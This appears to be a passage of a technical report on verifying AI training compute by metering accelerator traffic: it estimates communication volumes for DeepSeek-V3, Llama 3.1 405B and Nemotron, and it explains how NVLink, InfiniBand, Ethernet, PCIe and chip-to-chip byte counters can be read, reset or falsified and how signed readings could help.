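DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's technical report, the model has a hidden width of 7,168, the router picks 8 of 256 experts, and each layer's experts occupy 64 accelerators. The formula gives 452 KB per token for each expert layer, and 26 MB for all 58. DeepSeek used one byte per number when sending data to the experts and two when returning it, which lowers the figure to 339 KB per layer.

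The 2,048 accelerators formed 16 pipeline stages of 128 accelerators each. At the full batch of about 63 million tokens, each accelerator processed about 490,000 tokens per step and held an average of 3.6 expert layers, so it sent about 600 GB of expert traffic. Gradient traffic was only 5 or 6 GB at two bytes per value, because most of the parameters belong to experts and each expert was stored on only two accelerators, so its gradients were added across just those two.

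DeepSeek's routing also divides the traffic between links. A token may go to experts in at most four servers. The software sends one copy to each server over InfiniBand, and the receiving accelerator passes it on over NVLink to the others that need it. *RailX* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a new network design, describes similar forwarding inside the sending server. As a result, the network carries at most half of what the formula predicts. The same activations may also appear on both the InfiniBand and the NVLink meters, so adding the two readings could count them twice.

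### Llama 3.1 405B, one step at a time

Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models gives enough detail to estimate the traffic of a full training step. For the main part of the training, Meta used 16,384 accelerators with 8-way tensor parallelism and 16 pipeline stages. Each copy of the model was therefore split over 128 accelerators, and there were 128 copies. The model has 126 layers, or 7.9 per stage on average. With a batch of 16 million tokens, each copy processed 125,000 tokens per step.

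The tensor-parallel traffic of one accelerator is 229 KB × 7.9 layers × 125,000 tokens, or about 226 GB. Its pipeline traffic is 1 GB if each accelerator sends an eighth of the stage's output. Meta interleaved its stages, which multiplies the pipeline traffic by up to 8, since an accelerator with about eight layers can hold at most about eight separate groups of layers.

The earlier figure of almost 13 GB of gradient traffic per accelerator was based on two bytes per value. But according to Meta's paper, the accelerators added up gradients in four-byte numbers to keep training stable. With 3.16 billion parameters on each accelerator, the reduce-scatter therefore sends 12.6 GB. The all-gather that distributes the updated parameters sends another 6.3 GB if the parameters take two bytes each, for a total of 18.8 GB. Slides by Narayanan on Megatron show the same mixture of four-byte gradients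 and two-byte parameters. A verifier who assumed two bytes throughout would overestimate parameters × steps by 50%.

| Traffic | Usual link | Grows with | Sent by one accelerator per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-parallel | NVLink | tokens | 226 GB |
| Pipeline | network between servers | tokens | 1 to 8 GB |
| Gradients and updated parameters | network between servers | steps | 18.8 GB (12.6 GB if all values take two bytes) |

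The network traffic changed late in training, when Meta lengthened the texts. Feng and colleagues report that the maximum length rose from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in six stages, and that Meta used context parallelism only for the long texts. At 128,000 tokens, Meta divided each text among 16 accelerators and ran 8 copies of the model instead of 128. Each accelerator still handled 125,000 tokens, so the tensor-parallel traffic remained at 226 GB. The gradient traffic also stayed the same, because 128 accelerators (8 × 16) still held each part of the model. Gathering keys and values for the 2 million tokens in each copy's share of the batch added about 15 GB. Tensor parallelism already filled the servers, so these bytes had to travel over the network. A verifier who mistook them for gradients would overestimate the gradient traffic by 80 percent.

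### Activations in a combined total

If a verifier had only one total for the Llama example, covering all links, about nine-tenths of it would be activations. If that total were 246 GB per step and the verifier mistook it for the gradient traffic of an ordinary two-byte all-reduce, they would divide by four bytes per parameter, multiply by 128, and estimate 7.9 trillion parameters, almost 20 times the model's real size.

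*UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for an in-house Huawei mixture-of-experts model with about 2 trillion parameters. In its analysis, tensor parallelism accounts for 52.9 percent of the traffic, context parallelism (which the paper calls sequence parallelism) for 44.1 percent, expert parallelism for 1.5 percent, data parallelism for 1.3 percent and pipeline parallelism for 0.1 percent. The expert share is much smaller than for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained without tensor parallelism. This difference shows how much the shares depend on the way a model is split.

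These shares are calculated, and the one recent measurement disagrees with them. In *NIXT*, Jia, Das and colleagues (2026) analyzed logs from the training of Nemotron-4 340B, an NVIDIA model, on 2,048 H100 accelerators. They used NCCL Inspector, a profiler that records exchanges made through NVIDIA's communication library. Exchanges between servers made up 70.4 percent of the logged bytes, and exchanges confined to NVLink made up 29.6 percent.

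The Nemotron run used 8-way tensor parallelism, 8 pipeline stages and 32 copies of the model. The model's hidden width is 18,432, and each accelerator held 12 layers. The interleaved schedule needs at least 8 microbatches per step, so if each microbatch held one text of 4,096 tokens, a copy would process at least 32,768 tokens per step. The formulas give at least 100 GB of tensor-parallel traffic per accelerator, compared with about 31 GB for gradients and parameters. NVLink should have carried at least three-quarters of the bytes.

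The log probably missed much of the tensor-parallel traffic. Jia and colleagues note that the profiler samples exchanges instead of recording all of them, so the captured volume varies from run to run. Training software can also carry out tensor-parallel exchanges with its own routines, which a profiler for NVIDIA's library wouldn't record. The log also omits pipeline transfers because it covers only group exchanges. The result is therefore weak evidence about the bytes on the links, but it is a good reason to doubt that software logs can replace link counters.

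### What activation traffic reveals about compute

A prover can lower each accelerator's gradient traffic by splitting the model further. If Meta had used 32 pipeline stages on the same 16,384 accelerators, each accelerator would have held half as many parameters and sent half as many gradient bytes. The tensor-parallel traffic wouldn't have changed, because each accelerator would have processed twice as many tokens through half as many layers.

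Tensor-parallel traffic also avoids the main weakness of gradient bytes as a measure of compute, their dependence on batch size. If the developer doubles the batch size and halves the number of steps, tensor-parallel traffic and compute both stay the same.

The relation is simple for a dense model. All accelerators in a copy together send 16h(t − 1) bytes per token per layer. A standard layer has about 12h² parameters, and training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, or 72h² per layer. Dividing the two gives

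training compute = 4.5 × h/(t − 1) × tensor-parallel bytes sent by all accelerators.

Training Llama 3.1 405B takes about 10,500 operations for each byte the accelerators send. The 16,384 accelerators together send 3.7 petabytes per step. Multiplying the two gives 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step, the same as 6 × 405 billion parameters × 16 million tokens.

The verifier needs h and t instead of the batch size. The compute estimate is proportional to the width, so a verifier who assumed half the true width would estimate half the true compute. Sequence parallelism and recomputation add exchanges that would raise the estimate by 25 to 75 percent unless the verifier allowed for them. A developer who doesn't use tensor parallelism sends none of the bytes this estimate relies on.

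Inference causes a more basic problem, because a trained model too large for one accelerator has to be split in the same ways. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it sends half as many tensor-parallel bytes per token as training. But it takes only a third of the arithmetic, so it sends 1.5 times as many bytes per operation.

*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (2025) compared predicted with observed traffic for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on small groups of accelerators. Traffic grew with the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer. With a prompt of 128 tokens, lengthening the answer from 128 to 512 tokens increased the traffic about 2.5 times. A large NVLink total could therefore come from a training run or a busy chatbot. Training and inference differ more in their traffic between groups of chips, and the limit that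 Scher and Thiergart propose for connections between pods relies on that difference.

### Separate totals for each type of link

Keeping separate totals for NVLink and the network solves part of the problem, because gradient bytes indicate the number of steps and tensor-parallel bytes indicate the number of tokens. Dividing tokens by steps gives the batch size, which can't be calculated from gradient bytes alone.

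Suppose the meters on one accelerator in the Llama run show 226 TB on NVLink and, after the verifier has subtracted pipeline traffic, 18.8 TB on the network. At 18.8 GB per step, the network total corresponds to 1,000 steps. Each token causes 1.81 MB of tensor-parallel traffic on the accelerator, so the NVLink total corresponds to 125 million tokens for this accelerator's copy of the model and 16 billion for all 128 copies. Dividing 16 billion tokens by 1,000 steps gives a batch of 16 million tokens. A verifier who knows the number of interleaved groups can also use the token count to calculate how much pipeline traffic to subtract.

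Keeping a separate total for each network can also exclude unrelated transfers from the estimate. Avesani and colleagues distinguish the network that connects accelerators for training from a second one used to load data, save checkpoints (stored intermediate versions of the model) and manage the cluster. Bytes on the second network are weak evidence of the number of training steps or tokens.

The division by link works best when tensor parallelism fills a whole server, because all other accelerators with the same part of the model are then in other servers and the gradients have to use the network. In a smaller run by Jia and colleagues, a model with 15 billion parameters needed only 2-way tensor parallelism, so each server of eight accelerators held four copies. The gradient exchange involved 1,024 accelerators in 256 servers, so it could use NVLink for part of the way. The verifier would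 have to subtract these gradient bytes from the NVLink total before using it to count tokens.

Newer hardware makes such mixtures more likely. NVIDIA's NVL72 connects 72 accelerators in a rack by NVLink, enough for expert parallelism or several copies of a mid-sized model. In Liao and colleagues' design, the type of link provides no information, because Huawei uses a single technology, Unified Bus, for every connection from the circuit board to the data center. Tensor-parallel traffic would still stay mostly within about a meter, so the verifier could keep separate totals for connections within racks and between them.

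## Reading the byte counters that links already have

A byte counter is a hardware register that totals the data a link has sent or received. Much of today's hardware already has separate counters for NVLink and the network, because operators use them to find slow or faulty links. Software reads a counter at the start and end of a period, and the difference is the traffic in between. To convert that difference into bytes of gradient, a verifier has to know the counter's unit, whether it counts packet headers, its maximum value, and whether anything reset it between the two readings.

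### NVLink

NVIDIA's A100 accelerator has 12 NVLink links and the H100 has 18, each with its own counts of data sent and received. The simplest way to read these counts is with `nvidia-smi`, the command-line tool that comes with NVIDIA's driver. `nvidia-smi nvlink -gt d` prints the payload, which is the data that software transfers over the link. With `r` in place of `d`, it prints the payload plus protocol overhead, if the hardware supports this. Both numbers are in KiB (1,024 bytes).

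A thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Got a message "Failed to get throughput counters"*, includes a reading from a server with four A100 accelerators. On the first accelerator, each link had sent about 49.6 million KiB, and the 12 links together had sent 595,153,232 KiB, or 609.4 GB. Treating a KiB as 1,000 bytes instead of 1,024 would give 595.2 GB, which is 2.3 percent too low. The command was for payload data, but the output labels the numbers "Raw Tx" and "Raw Rx", which suggests that they include overhead. A verifier should therefore record the exact command along with the reading.

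The same reading shows how closely the counts at the two ends of a link can agree. The four accelerators had sent 2.44 TB in total and received the same amount to within 8 KiB. Matching the ends of links by their totals gives pairs that differ by at most 12 KiB, and in each pair the accelerator further down the list has the slightly higher count. This would happen if the tool read the accelerators one after another while a little data was still passing. This is only one reading from one server, but it suggests that a verifier could require the two counts to agree very closely. A prover who lowered the count on one accelerator would then have to lower the counts on its neighbors too.

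Programs can get the same totals from the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). NVIDIA's *Field Value Enums* lists four NVLink throughput fields, for payload and for payload plus overhead in each direction. A program can specify one link or pass a special value to get the sum over all links. For fifth-generation NVLink, which NVIDIA introduced with its Blackwell accelerators, NVML also reports the total bytes and packets on each link.

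Links sometimes damage data and have to resend it, which could inflate a byte total. NVIDIA does not specify whether the fifth-generation total includes resent data, but separate fields count the blocks a link has transmitted and the blocks it has retried. Retries make no practical difference if they are one block in 10,000, but if they are several percent, the verifier has to find out whether the total includes them.

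The NVLink counts that NVML returns are unlikely to overflow. An older NVML call returned them as 64-bit numbers, and a 64-bit count of KiB would take more than 1,000 years to overflow at the H100's full NVLink speed of 450 GB/s in each direction. The hardware register behind the count could be narrower, and NVIDIA does not give its width. NVIDIA warns in its field list that the PCIe byte values can wrap around to zero, but gives no such warning for NVLink.

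Resets are a more likely cause of a wrong total. Earlier versions of NVML let a program reset the NVLink traffic counters, freeze them, or choose what they counted. An operator could have frozen a counter before a training run and released it afterwards. NVIDIA's *NvLink Methods* now lists these controls as no longer supported, although a program can still reset the separate counters for link errors. NVIDIA does not specify what happens to the traffic totals when the operator reloads the driver, resets the accelerator or turns off the power. It does specify that its energy meter counts from the last driver reload. Until tests show otherwise, a verifier should assume that the NVLink totals can restart too.

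Operators of large clusters usually collect such data with NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), which identifies each measurement by a field number. According to NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, field 1011 gives the bytes sent over NVLink, including headers and payload, and field 1201 gives the total bytes sent over all fifth-generation links. Field 1201 does not work on earlier generations, including the fourth-generation links of the H100. The NVML totals are the safer choice on an H100 because NVIDIA does not describe field 1011 as cumulative, as it does one of its PCIe fields.

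The DCGM names have also changed between releases. In an earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Field Identifiers*, field 1201 has a different name but the same number. A verifier who keeps records for years should therefore store the field number and the software version.

In many servers and racks, the accelerators connect through NVSwitch chips instead of directly to one another. DCGM has fields for the data sent and received at each NVSwitch port and for the device and link at the other end, so the verifier can compare what an accelerator sent with what the switch received from it. This comparison would expose a change to one counter, but not a modified copy of DCGM that altered both numbers consistently.

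### InfiniBand

An InfiniBand port counts its outgoing traffic in a counter called Xmit Data (transmit data). NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Port Counters* labels this counter "in bytes" but describes it as the number of octets divided by four. An octet is one byte, so the verifier has to multiply the reading by four. Someone who followed the label would estimate a quarter of the real traffic and therefore a quarter of the model's real size.

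The count covers a data packet's headers, its payload and the first of its two checksums. It leaves out the markers around the packet, the final checksum, and the small packets that control the flow of data. For a packet with 4,096 bytes of payload, the counted headers and checksum typically add about 24 bytes, or 0.6 percent of the payload. Packets that contain errors may also count. If a packet gets lost and the adapter sends it again, the port should count both transmissions.

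NVIDIA's description of the matching receive counter is obviously mistaken, because it excludes the octets that the transmit counter includes, which would leave nothing to count. Engineers watching for congestion can ignore the error, but a treaty or regulation that relied on the counter would need a better definition.

InfiniBand has a 32-bit and a 64-bit version of the transmit counter, which last for very different lengths of time. On a link of 400 Gbit/s, or 50 GB/s:

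| Version | Highest count | Data at that count | Time at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 4.29 billion | 17.2 GB | 0.34 seconds |
| 64-bit | 1.84 × 10¹⁹ | 73.8 million TB | 47 years |

The 32-bit version stops at its maximum and records no further traffic until software resets it. If it wrapped around instead, a verifier who read it often enough could work out how many times it had wrapped. In the Llama 3.1 405B example, each accelerator sent 18.8 GB of gradients and parameters per step, so a 32-bit InfiniBand counter on that traffic would stop before the end of the first step. The difference between any two later readings would be zero.

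On Linux, the common tool `perfquery` shows the 32-bit counters by default and needs the option `-x` to show the 64-bit ones. Linux also provides the transmit total as a file called `port_xmit_data`, and NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager collects the counters from ports across a whole network. InfiniBand's management protocol lets software reset both versions of the counters, and `perfquery` has an option to do so after each reading. Someone who resets them for routine maintenance would erase the verifier's starting point without intending to cheat.

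### Ethernet

An Ethernet adapter can count the same data at several points on its way out of the server, and training traffic does not pass all of them. NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters use a Linux driver called mlx5, and the Linux kernel documentation's *Ethtool counters* (2023) divides its counters into groups. The driver keeps some counters in software. Virtual port counters measure data where a physical or virtual machine connects to the adapter's built-in switch, and physical port counters measure what goes out on the cable.

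Training software usually sends data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network adapter copies data from one server's memory to another's without involving the operating system. The adapter's driver never handles these packets, so it does not count them. Linux's usual command for network totals, `ip -s link`, may therefore show only a few gigabytes of logins and file transfers on an adapter that has sent many terabytes of gradients.

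The command `ethtool -S` prints the hardware counters that do include this traffic. For a physical port, `tx_bytes_phy` counts the bytes transmitted. For a virtual port, `tx_vport_rdma_unicast_bytes` counts the RDMA bytes, which `tx_vport_unicast_bytes` leaves out. The physical port's counters are not visible inside a virtual machine, so a verifier working in a rented one would have to use the virtual port's RDMA counter. The cloud provider could read the physical port's counters.

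Adding up every counter with "bytes" in its name would count some traffic twice, because the driver has special counters for data that the adapter processed in an accelerated way, and the ordinary totals usually include that data too. The adapter also keeps a byte count for each of eight priority levels. If the operator gives training traffic its own level, the verifier can use these counts to separate it from storage and other traffic on the same cable.

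The physical-port counters are in plain bytes, and `ethtool` returns them as 64-bit values, which would take almost 12 years to overflow at 400 Gbit/s. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the receive total includes the Ethernet header and final checksum, and the transmit total presumably does too. Each packet of RDMA traffic over Ethernet then adds about 62 bytes of headers and checksums, which is 1.5 percent of a 4,096-byte payload or about 6 percent of a 1,024-byte one. The adapter also counts packets, so the verifier can subtract 62 bytes for each one instead of guessing the packet size. Retransmitted packets add to the totals again, as on InfiniBand.

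The driver's software totals return to zero when the operator reloads the driver. The kernel documentation does not specify what resets the hardware totals, so a verifier would have to test this for each adapter and firmware version.

Recent adapters also have a faster way to read their counters. NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Diag* describes a system for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and BlueField-3 adapters in which the firmware stores samples in a buffer, for example every 100 microseconds, and software collects them later. It was designed to show short bursts, and several of its settings make it unsuitable for a running total:

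- In one output format, the values have only 32 bits. A count of plain bytes would exceed that range in 0.09 seconds at 400 Gbit/s.
- During continuous sampling, new samples overwrite the oldest ones when the buffer is full. If the software reads too slowly, it loses samples.
- In a mode that starts all measurements at the same instant, the counters stop while the adapter collects each sample, so any data sent during that time is missing. In the same mode, the user can have the counters cleared at the start of every sampling period.

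If nobody clears the counters and the output is 64-bit, the system can report the total bytes sent on the physical port. This total excludes loopback traffic, which the adapter sends back to its own server, but the total for bytes received includes it. The two totals can therefore differ even when all the counters work correctly.

### AMD accelerators and Google TPUs

xGMI is AMD's counterpart to NVLink. On MI300 accelerators, the driver reports running totals, in kilobytes, of the data read and written over each xGMI link, and AMD's management tool `amd-smi` can display these totals. Reads and writes move data in opposite directions, so a verifier has to check which total counts bytes sent before applying the formulas for gradient traffic.

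Google's TPUs exchange most of their data over dedicated links called the inter-chip interconnect. Google's cloud monitoring service reports the bytes that a TPU's host machine sends over the ordinary network. That count helps measure traffic between separate groups of TPUs, but it leaves out the dedicated links, which carry the gradients within a group.

### From two readings to bytes sent

The table converts one pair of readings for each type of link. The NVLink column starts from the forum reading, summed over the 12 links of the first accelerator. The other readings are invented to match traffic calculated earlier.

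| | NVLink (payload) | InfiniBand (64-bit) | Ethernet (physical port) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 595,153,232 | 3,120,000,000,000 | 51,400,000,000,000 |
| Second reading | 2,938,903,232 | 4,118,300,000,000 | 71,500,000,000,000 |
| Difference | 2,343,750,000 | 998,300,000,000 | 20,100,000,000,000 |
| Unit | 1,024 bytes | 4 bytes | 1 byte |
| Bytes counted | 2.40 TB | 3.99 TB | 20.1 TB |
| Headers and checksums, relative to payload | not counted | 0.6% | 1.5% |
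| Payload sent | 2.40 TB | 3.97 TB | 19.8 TB |

In the NVLink example, the four accelerators train the 8-billion-parameter model by ordinary data parallelism. Each one sends 24 GB per step, so 2.40 TB corresponds to 100 steps.

The InfiniBand example uses the same model on 1,024 accelerators with a two-level exchange. Each accelerator sends 3.97 GB per step to other servers. If every accelerator has its own network port, the reading corresponds to 1,000 steps.

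The Ethernet example is Llama 3.1 405B, again with one port per accelerator. Over 1,000 steps, each accelerator sends 18.8 TB of gradients and parameters, plus at least 1 TB of pipeline traffic. Headers add another 0.3 TB. This has little effect on the gradient estimate, but it is almost a third of the smallest pipeline estimate, so a verifier checking pipeline traffic separately would have to subtract the headers first.

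### The counters as evidence

All of these conversions assume that the readings are genuine, but a prover who wants to hide a training run has a reason to falsify them. Every tool described above runs on the prover's machines, and a prover with full control of a server could modify the driver or edit the tool's output. NVIDIA supplies a command, `dcgmi test`, that injects values into certain DCGM fields so that operators can test their monitoring, which means a number from DCGM need not have come from the hardware. NVIDIA's general description of the command does not specify whether it accepts the NVLink fields.

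The prover might not have to falsify anything if it can reset the counter. Suppose the counter reads 50 TB in January, the prover resets it at 60 TB in March, and it reads 70 TB in June. The link sent 80 TB between the two readings (10 TB before the reset and 70 TB after it), but the readings differ by only 20 TB. A reset is obvious only when the second reading is lower than the first. More frequent readings make resets easier to notice, but the verifier would then depend on the prover's software to deliver all of them.

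A trustworthy total would therefore have to survive driver reloads, resets and power cuts. A simpler alternative would be a register that counts how often the total has started over, with a permanent record of its last value each time. NVIDIA has removed the software reset for NVLink traffic, which helps, but it does not promise that the total survives a restart. InfiniBand counters are worse in this respect because resetting them is a normal management function.

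The verifier also has to know which chip a reading came from. Otherwise, the prover could submit the low byte count of an idle accelerator in place of the count from one used for training. DCGM reports a serial number and a unique identifier for each NVIDIA accelerator. On some systems, it can also report the chassis serial number and the chip's slot. These details are enough to identify the chips if the prover is honest, but they reach the verifier through the same software as the byte counts, so a prover who can change the counts can also change the identifiers.

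A digital signature would solve much of this problem. An accelerator or adapter could sign its byte total and identity, as is done for activity readings in the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe. The signed message would also have to include a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the prover could not resubmit an old reading. It would have to describe the firmware too, because the firmware may read the register, and altered firmware could sign a false total with a genuine key.

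None of the tools described above returns a signed byte total for NVLink, InfiniBand or Ethernet, but some of the hardware needed to produce one already exists. NVIDIA's accelerators since the H100 can sign a report on their firmware, which customers use to check a machine before trusting it with confidential data. DCGM also reports the firmware version, but without a signature. A manufacturer might be able to add NVLink totals to the signed report without designing a new chip, if the part of the chip that signs it can read the traffic registers securely.

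For network traffic, the verifier could rely less on the prover's software by choosing where to read the counters. BlueField-3 adapters have their own processor, which can run NVIDIA's telemetry software instead of the server. If the verifier controlled that processor, a prover that controlled only the server could not edit the readings, although it would still have physical access to the adapter. The verifier could also own the network switches and count the bytes that arrive at each port, without using the prover's adapters for the measurement. NVLink offers fewer such options because its switches are inside the same server or rack as the accelerators, so a signed reading would be most valuable for NVLink.

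## Covering traffic through PCIe and host memory

Counters on NVLink and on the network ports still leave gaps, because accelerators can also exchange data over PCIe, through the host computer's memory, or over a direct link to an attached processor. NVIDIA's Grace processors have such a link, called NVLink-C2C (chip-to-chip). Despite its name, it connects an accelerator to a processor and has byte counters of its own. A complete meter has to cover every route by which data can leave the accelerator:

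| Route out of the accelerator | Ordinary use | Counter on the accelerator | Counters further along |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink to another accelerator | first choice within a server | NVLink | NVSwitch ports |
| PCIe to another accelerator | servers without NVLink | PCIe | PCIe counter of the other accelerator |
| PCIe to host memory | when direct access is impossible or slow | PCIe | processor's PCIe counters; network port if the data travels on |
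| PCIe to the network card | exchanges between servers | PCIe | network port |
| Chip-to-chip link to the processor | host memory, and network cards attached to the processor | chip-to-chip | processor's own counters; network port if the data travels on |

### How NCCL chooses a route

Training software usually leaves the choice of route to NCCL, a library that NVIDIA describes as handling any communication between accelerators, whether over PCIe, NVLink or a network. NCCL detects how the hardware is connected and chooses accordingly. Hu and colleagues found that version 2.19.1 uses NVLink within a server if there is any. If not, one accelerator can read and write another's memory directly over PCIe. NVIDIA's *GPU troubleshooting* gives the example of a healthy PCIe-based server in which all eight accelerators can reach one another this way. An NVLink meter would record no traffic during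 a training run on a server without NVLink.

NCCL sends data through host memory when direct access is unavailable, and sometimes when it is available. Many servers have two processors, each with its own group of accelerators, and processors often handle direct PCIe transfers between the two groups badly. The transfer can then be faster if the software controlling one accelerator writes the data to shared host memory and the software controlling the other reads it from there. Hu and colleagues found that on some of these servers, NCCL instead sends data between accelerators in the same server out through one network card and back through another. A verifier who used the network-port total to measure traffic between servers would therefore overestimate that traffic.

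The fastest method for exchanges between servers is GPUDirect RDMA, in which the network card reads the accelerator's memory directly. NCCL version 2.19.1 used it only when the card and the accelerator were on the same PCIe switch. Otherwise, the accelerator copies the data to host memory and the network card fetches it from there. Network cards without RDMA always use this second route. NCCL's LL protocol for small messages also keeps its buffer in host memory, even on hardware that supports direct access. The same two accelerators can therefore use both routes within one training step.

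On machines with Grace processors, the route also depends on the server design. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.27.3* turned on GPUDirect RDMA by default for machines with a chip-to-chip link. If the network card is attached to the processor, the data crosses that link on its way to the card. NVIDIA's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* describes a newer design on some Grace Blackwell machines, called Direct NIC, in which the network card has one PCIe connection to the processor and a faster one straight to the accelerator. The same gradient exchange would appear on the accelerator's chip-to-chip counter in the first design and on its PCIe counter in the second.

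### PCIe and chip-to-chip counters

DCGM reports the bytes an accelerator sends over PCIe in field 1009 and the bytes it receives in field 1010. NVIDIA defines the direction relative to the accelerator, so a copy from the accelerator to host memory counts as sent. Each count combines traffic with other accelerators, host memory and network cards, so it includes every PCIe route but does not show how much data took each one.

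Both PCIe fields include packet headers. According to a reply in the forum thread *What does the metric "pcie throughput" mean specifically?*, the PCIe readings in NVIDIA's profiling tools also include everything that crosses the bus. With Avesani and colleagues' figure of 5 to 10 percent overhead, 100 GB of gradients would show up as 105 to 110 GB. NVIDIA does not describe either field as a running total, so a verifier would have to test what the fields return over a long run.

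DCGM has four fields for the chip-to-chip link, which give the bytes sent and received, with and without headers. Field 1077, which counts the bytes sent without headers, is the most useful because it needs no correction for them.

Grace processors have their own monitoring units, which could be used to check the accelerator's readings. The Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* lists the traffic each unit monitors on a Grace Hopper machine, where each Grace processor has a Hopper accelerator attached. Two units monitor data arriving from the accelerator, and which one counts a transfer depends on how the hardware translates its memory addresses. A verifier who read only one of these units could miss much of the traffic. Other units cover PCIe devices, the processor's own traffic, and data from a second processor in the same server.

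The unit that measures data from the second processor cannot separate the traffic of accelerators on that side from the traffic of PCIe devices there. Adding the readings of both processors can also count data twice. When an accelerator writes to memory attached to the other processor, its own processor counts the data as it leaves and the other processor counts it as it arrives.

The Linux kernel documentation's *NVIDIA Tegra410 SoC Uncore Performance Monitoring Unit (PMU)* describes a newer NVIDIA processor design whose monitoring unit for the chip-to-chip link counts requests and delays but not bytes. Its PCIe unit does count bytes, and it can separate them by destination, such as host memory, accelerator memory or another PCIe device. A verifier could use the PCIe unit to measure what a network card writes into an accelerator's memory through the processor. The accelerator's counter would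 be the most direct source for the accelerator's own traffic to the processor.

On both designs, monitoring software has to start these processor-side counters for each measurement, whereas a network port keeps permanent totals. A verifier would therefore have to keep the counters running for the whole training run.

An external meter would not rely on the chip's counters, but the chip-to-chip link is hard to reach from outside. Baker and colleagues consider network taps that operators could add to existing accelerators, but note that the strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Tapping the chip-to-chip link would probably also require such hardware, because the link connects two chips on the same module without a cable.

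### Counting each byte once

A verifier who reads only the NVLink counters misses every exchange that uses another route. But adding up all available counters overstates the traffic, because a gradient sent to another server crosses the accelerator's PCIe connection and then the network port, and both count it. If the data also passes through host memory, a counter on the processor can record it twice more, when the accelerator writes it and when the network card reads it.

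Both errors disappear in most cases if the verifier counts data only where it leaves an accelerator:

bytes sent = NVLink bytes sent + PCIe bytes sent + chip-to-chip bytes sent.

The verifier subtracts headers from each term and adds the results for all accelerators. It excludes counters on switches, network ports and processors from the sum, although they are useful for checking it. It also excludes counters of bytes received, because data that one accelerator receives from another is already in the sender's total.

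This rule also works when the hardware reroutes traffic after it leaves the accelerator. According to NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide, virtualization can redirect direct transfers between PCIe devices through the processor, and virtual machines need the PCIe feature involved in this redirection. A meter on the processor might count those transfers in a virtual machine but miss them on an ordinary server. The accelerator's own PCIe counter would show the same number of bytes in both cases.

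Suppose the 8-billion-parameter model trains by ordinary data parallelism on eight accelerators, four in each of two servers. A single ring connects all eight, so each accelerator sends 28 GB per step. In each server, three accelerators send to a neighbor over NVLink, and the fourth sends to the other server by GPUDirect RDMA. NCCL would normally run several rings in parallel, which spreads the traffic over more accelerators and network cards without changing the totals.

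| Data sent per step, without headers | Servers with NVLink | Servers without NVLink |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink counters | 168 GB | none |
| PCIe counters on the accelerators | 56 GB | 224 GB |
| Network ports | 56 GB | 56 GB |
| **Sum at the accelerators (correct)** | **224 GB** | **224 GB** |
| Sum of all counters | 280 GB | 280 GB |

With NVLink in the servers, a verifier who used only the NVLink counters would measure 168 GB and estimate a model of 6 billion parameters. A verifier who added all three rows would measure 280 GB and estimate 10 billion. Without NVLink, the NVLink and network-port counters together would record only the 56 GB that passed between the servers, a quarter of the traffic. The sum at the accelerators would remain correct even if the exchanges inside each server went through host memory, because each byte would still leave the sending accelerator only once.

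The rule fails when one accelerator forwards another's data. NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.28.3* enabled such a route by default on Grace Blackwell machines. An accelerator can reach a second accelerator's network card over NVLink, the chip-to-chip link and PCIe. The data leaves the first accelerator over NVLink and the second over the chip-to-chip link, so the sum at the accelerators counts it twice.

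If the example used this route for everything that passes between the servers, the NVLink counters would show 224 GB and the chip-to-chip counters 56 GB. The sum would be 280 GB, even though the verifier had followed the rule. The network-port total puts an upper bound on how much data could have been forwarded. If each byte passes through at most one extra accelerator, the excess is at most 56 GB, and the true total is between 224 and 280 GB. To narrow this range, the verifier would have to know which network card each accelerator used.

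### What the slower routes cost

Exchanges are slower over PCIe than over NVLink, which may discourage an operator from using PCIe to avoid an NVLink meter. The strength of this deterrent depends on what the accelerators exchange. A step of the Llama 3.1 405B run took roughly 6.2 seconds, and the table shows how long each accelerator's traffic in that step would take over different links at full speed. For PCIe, it uses NVIDIA's network rates of 400 Gbit/s for the fifth generation and 800 Gbit/s for the sixth.

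| Link | Speed in each direction | Tensor-parallel traffic (226 GB) | Gradients and parameters (18.8 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink on an H100 | 450 GB/s | 0.5 s | 0.04 s |
| Chip-to-chip link on Grace Hopper | 450 GB/s | 0.5 s | 0.04 s |
| PCIe, sixth generation | 100 GB/s | 2.3 s | 0.19 s |
| PCIe, fifth generation | 50 GB/s | 4.5 s | 0.38 s |

The tensor-parallel traffic would take about 4 seconds longer over fifth-generation PCIe than over NVLink. The accelerators need the results before they can continue, so most of this delay would lengthen the step from 6.2 seconds to perhaps 10, which few operators would accept for a long run.

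Exchanging the gradients would take only about a third of a second longer, or 5 percent of the step, and software can hide part of that delay by exchanging some gradients while still computing others. In large runs, most gradient traffic goes to other servers and already passes through PCIe on the way to the network card. The speed penalty therefore protects the token count, which a verifier can work out from tensor-parallel traffic, much better than the count of training steps.

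A route through host memory can be slower than these figures because the data has to cross one link into memory and another out of it, and several accelerators may share the same memory and processor. An operator can overlap the two transfers by sending the data in small pieces, but the processor still has to handle both.

A chip-to-chip link as fast as NVLink does not itself slow the exchange. Every byte still has to be written to host memory and read back, so the real speed would be lower than 450 GB/s, but it could be several times that of PCIe. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a Grace processor's chip-to-chip link has two ports, which connect to either one accelerator or two. Only two accelerators on the same processor could therefore exchange data entirely over this link, each probably with half its capacity. Data for any other accelerator would also have to cross a connection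 between processors or go through a network card. Even so, a verifier cannot leave the chip-to-chip link out of the meter on the grounds that it is too slow for training.

### PCIe traffic that is not synchronization

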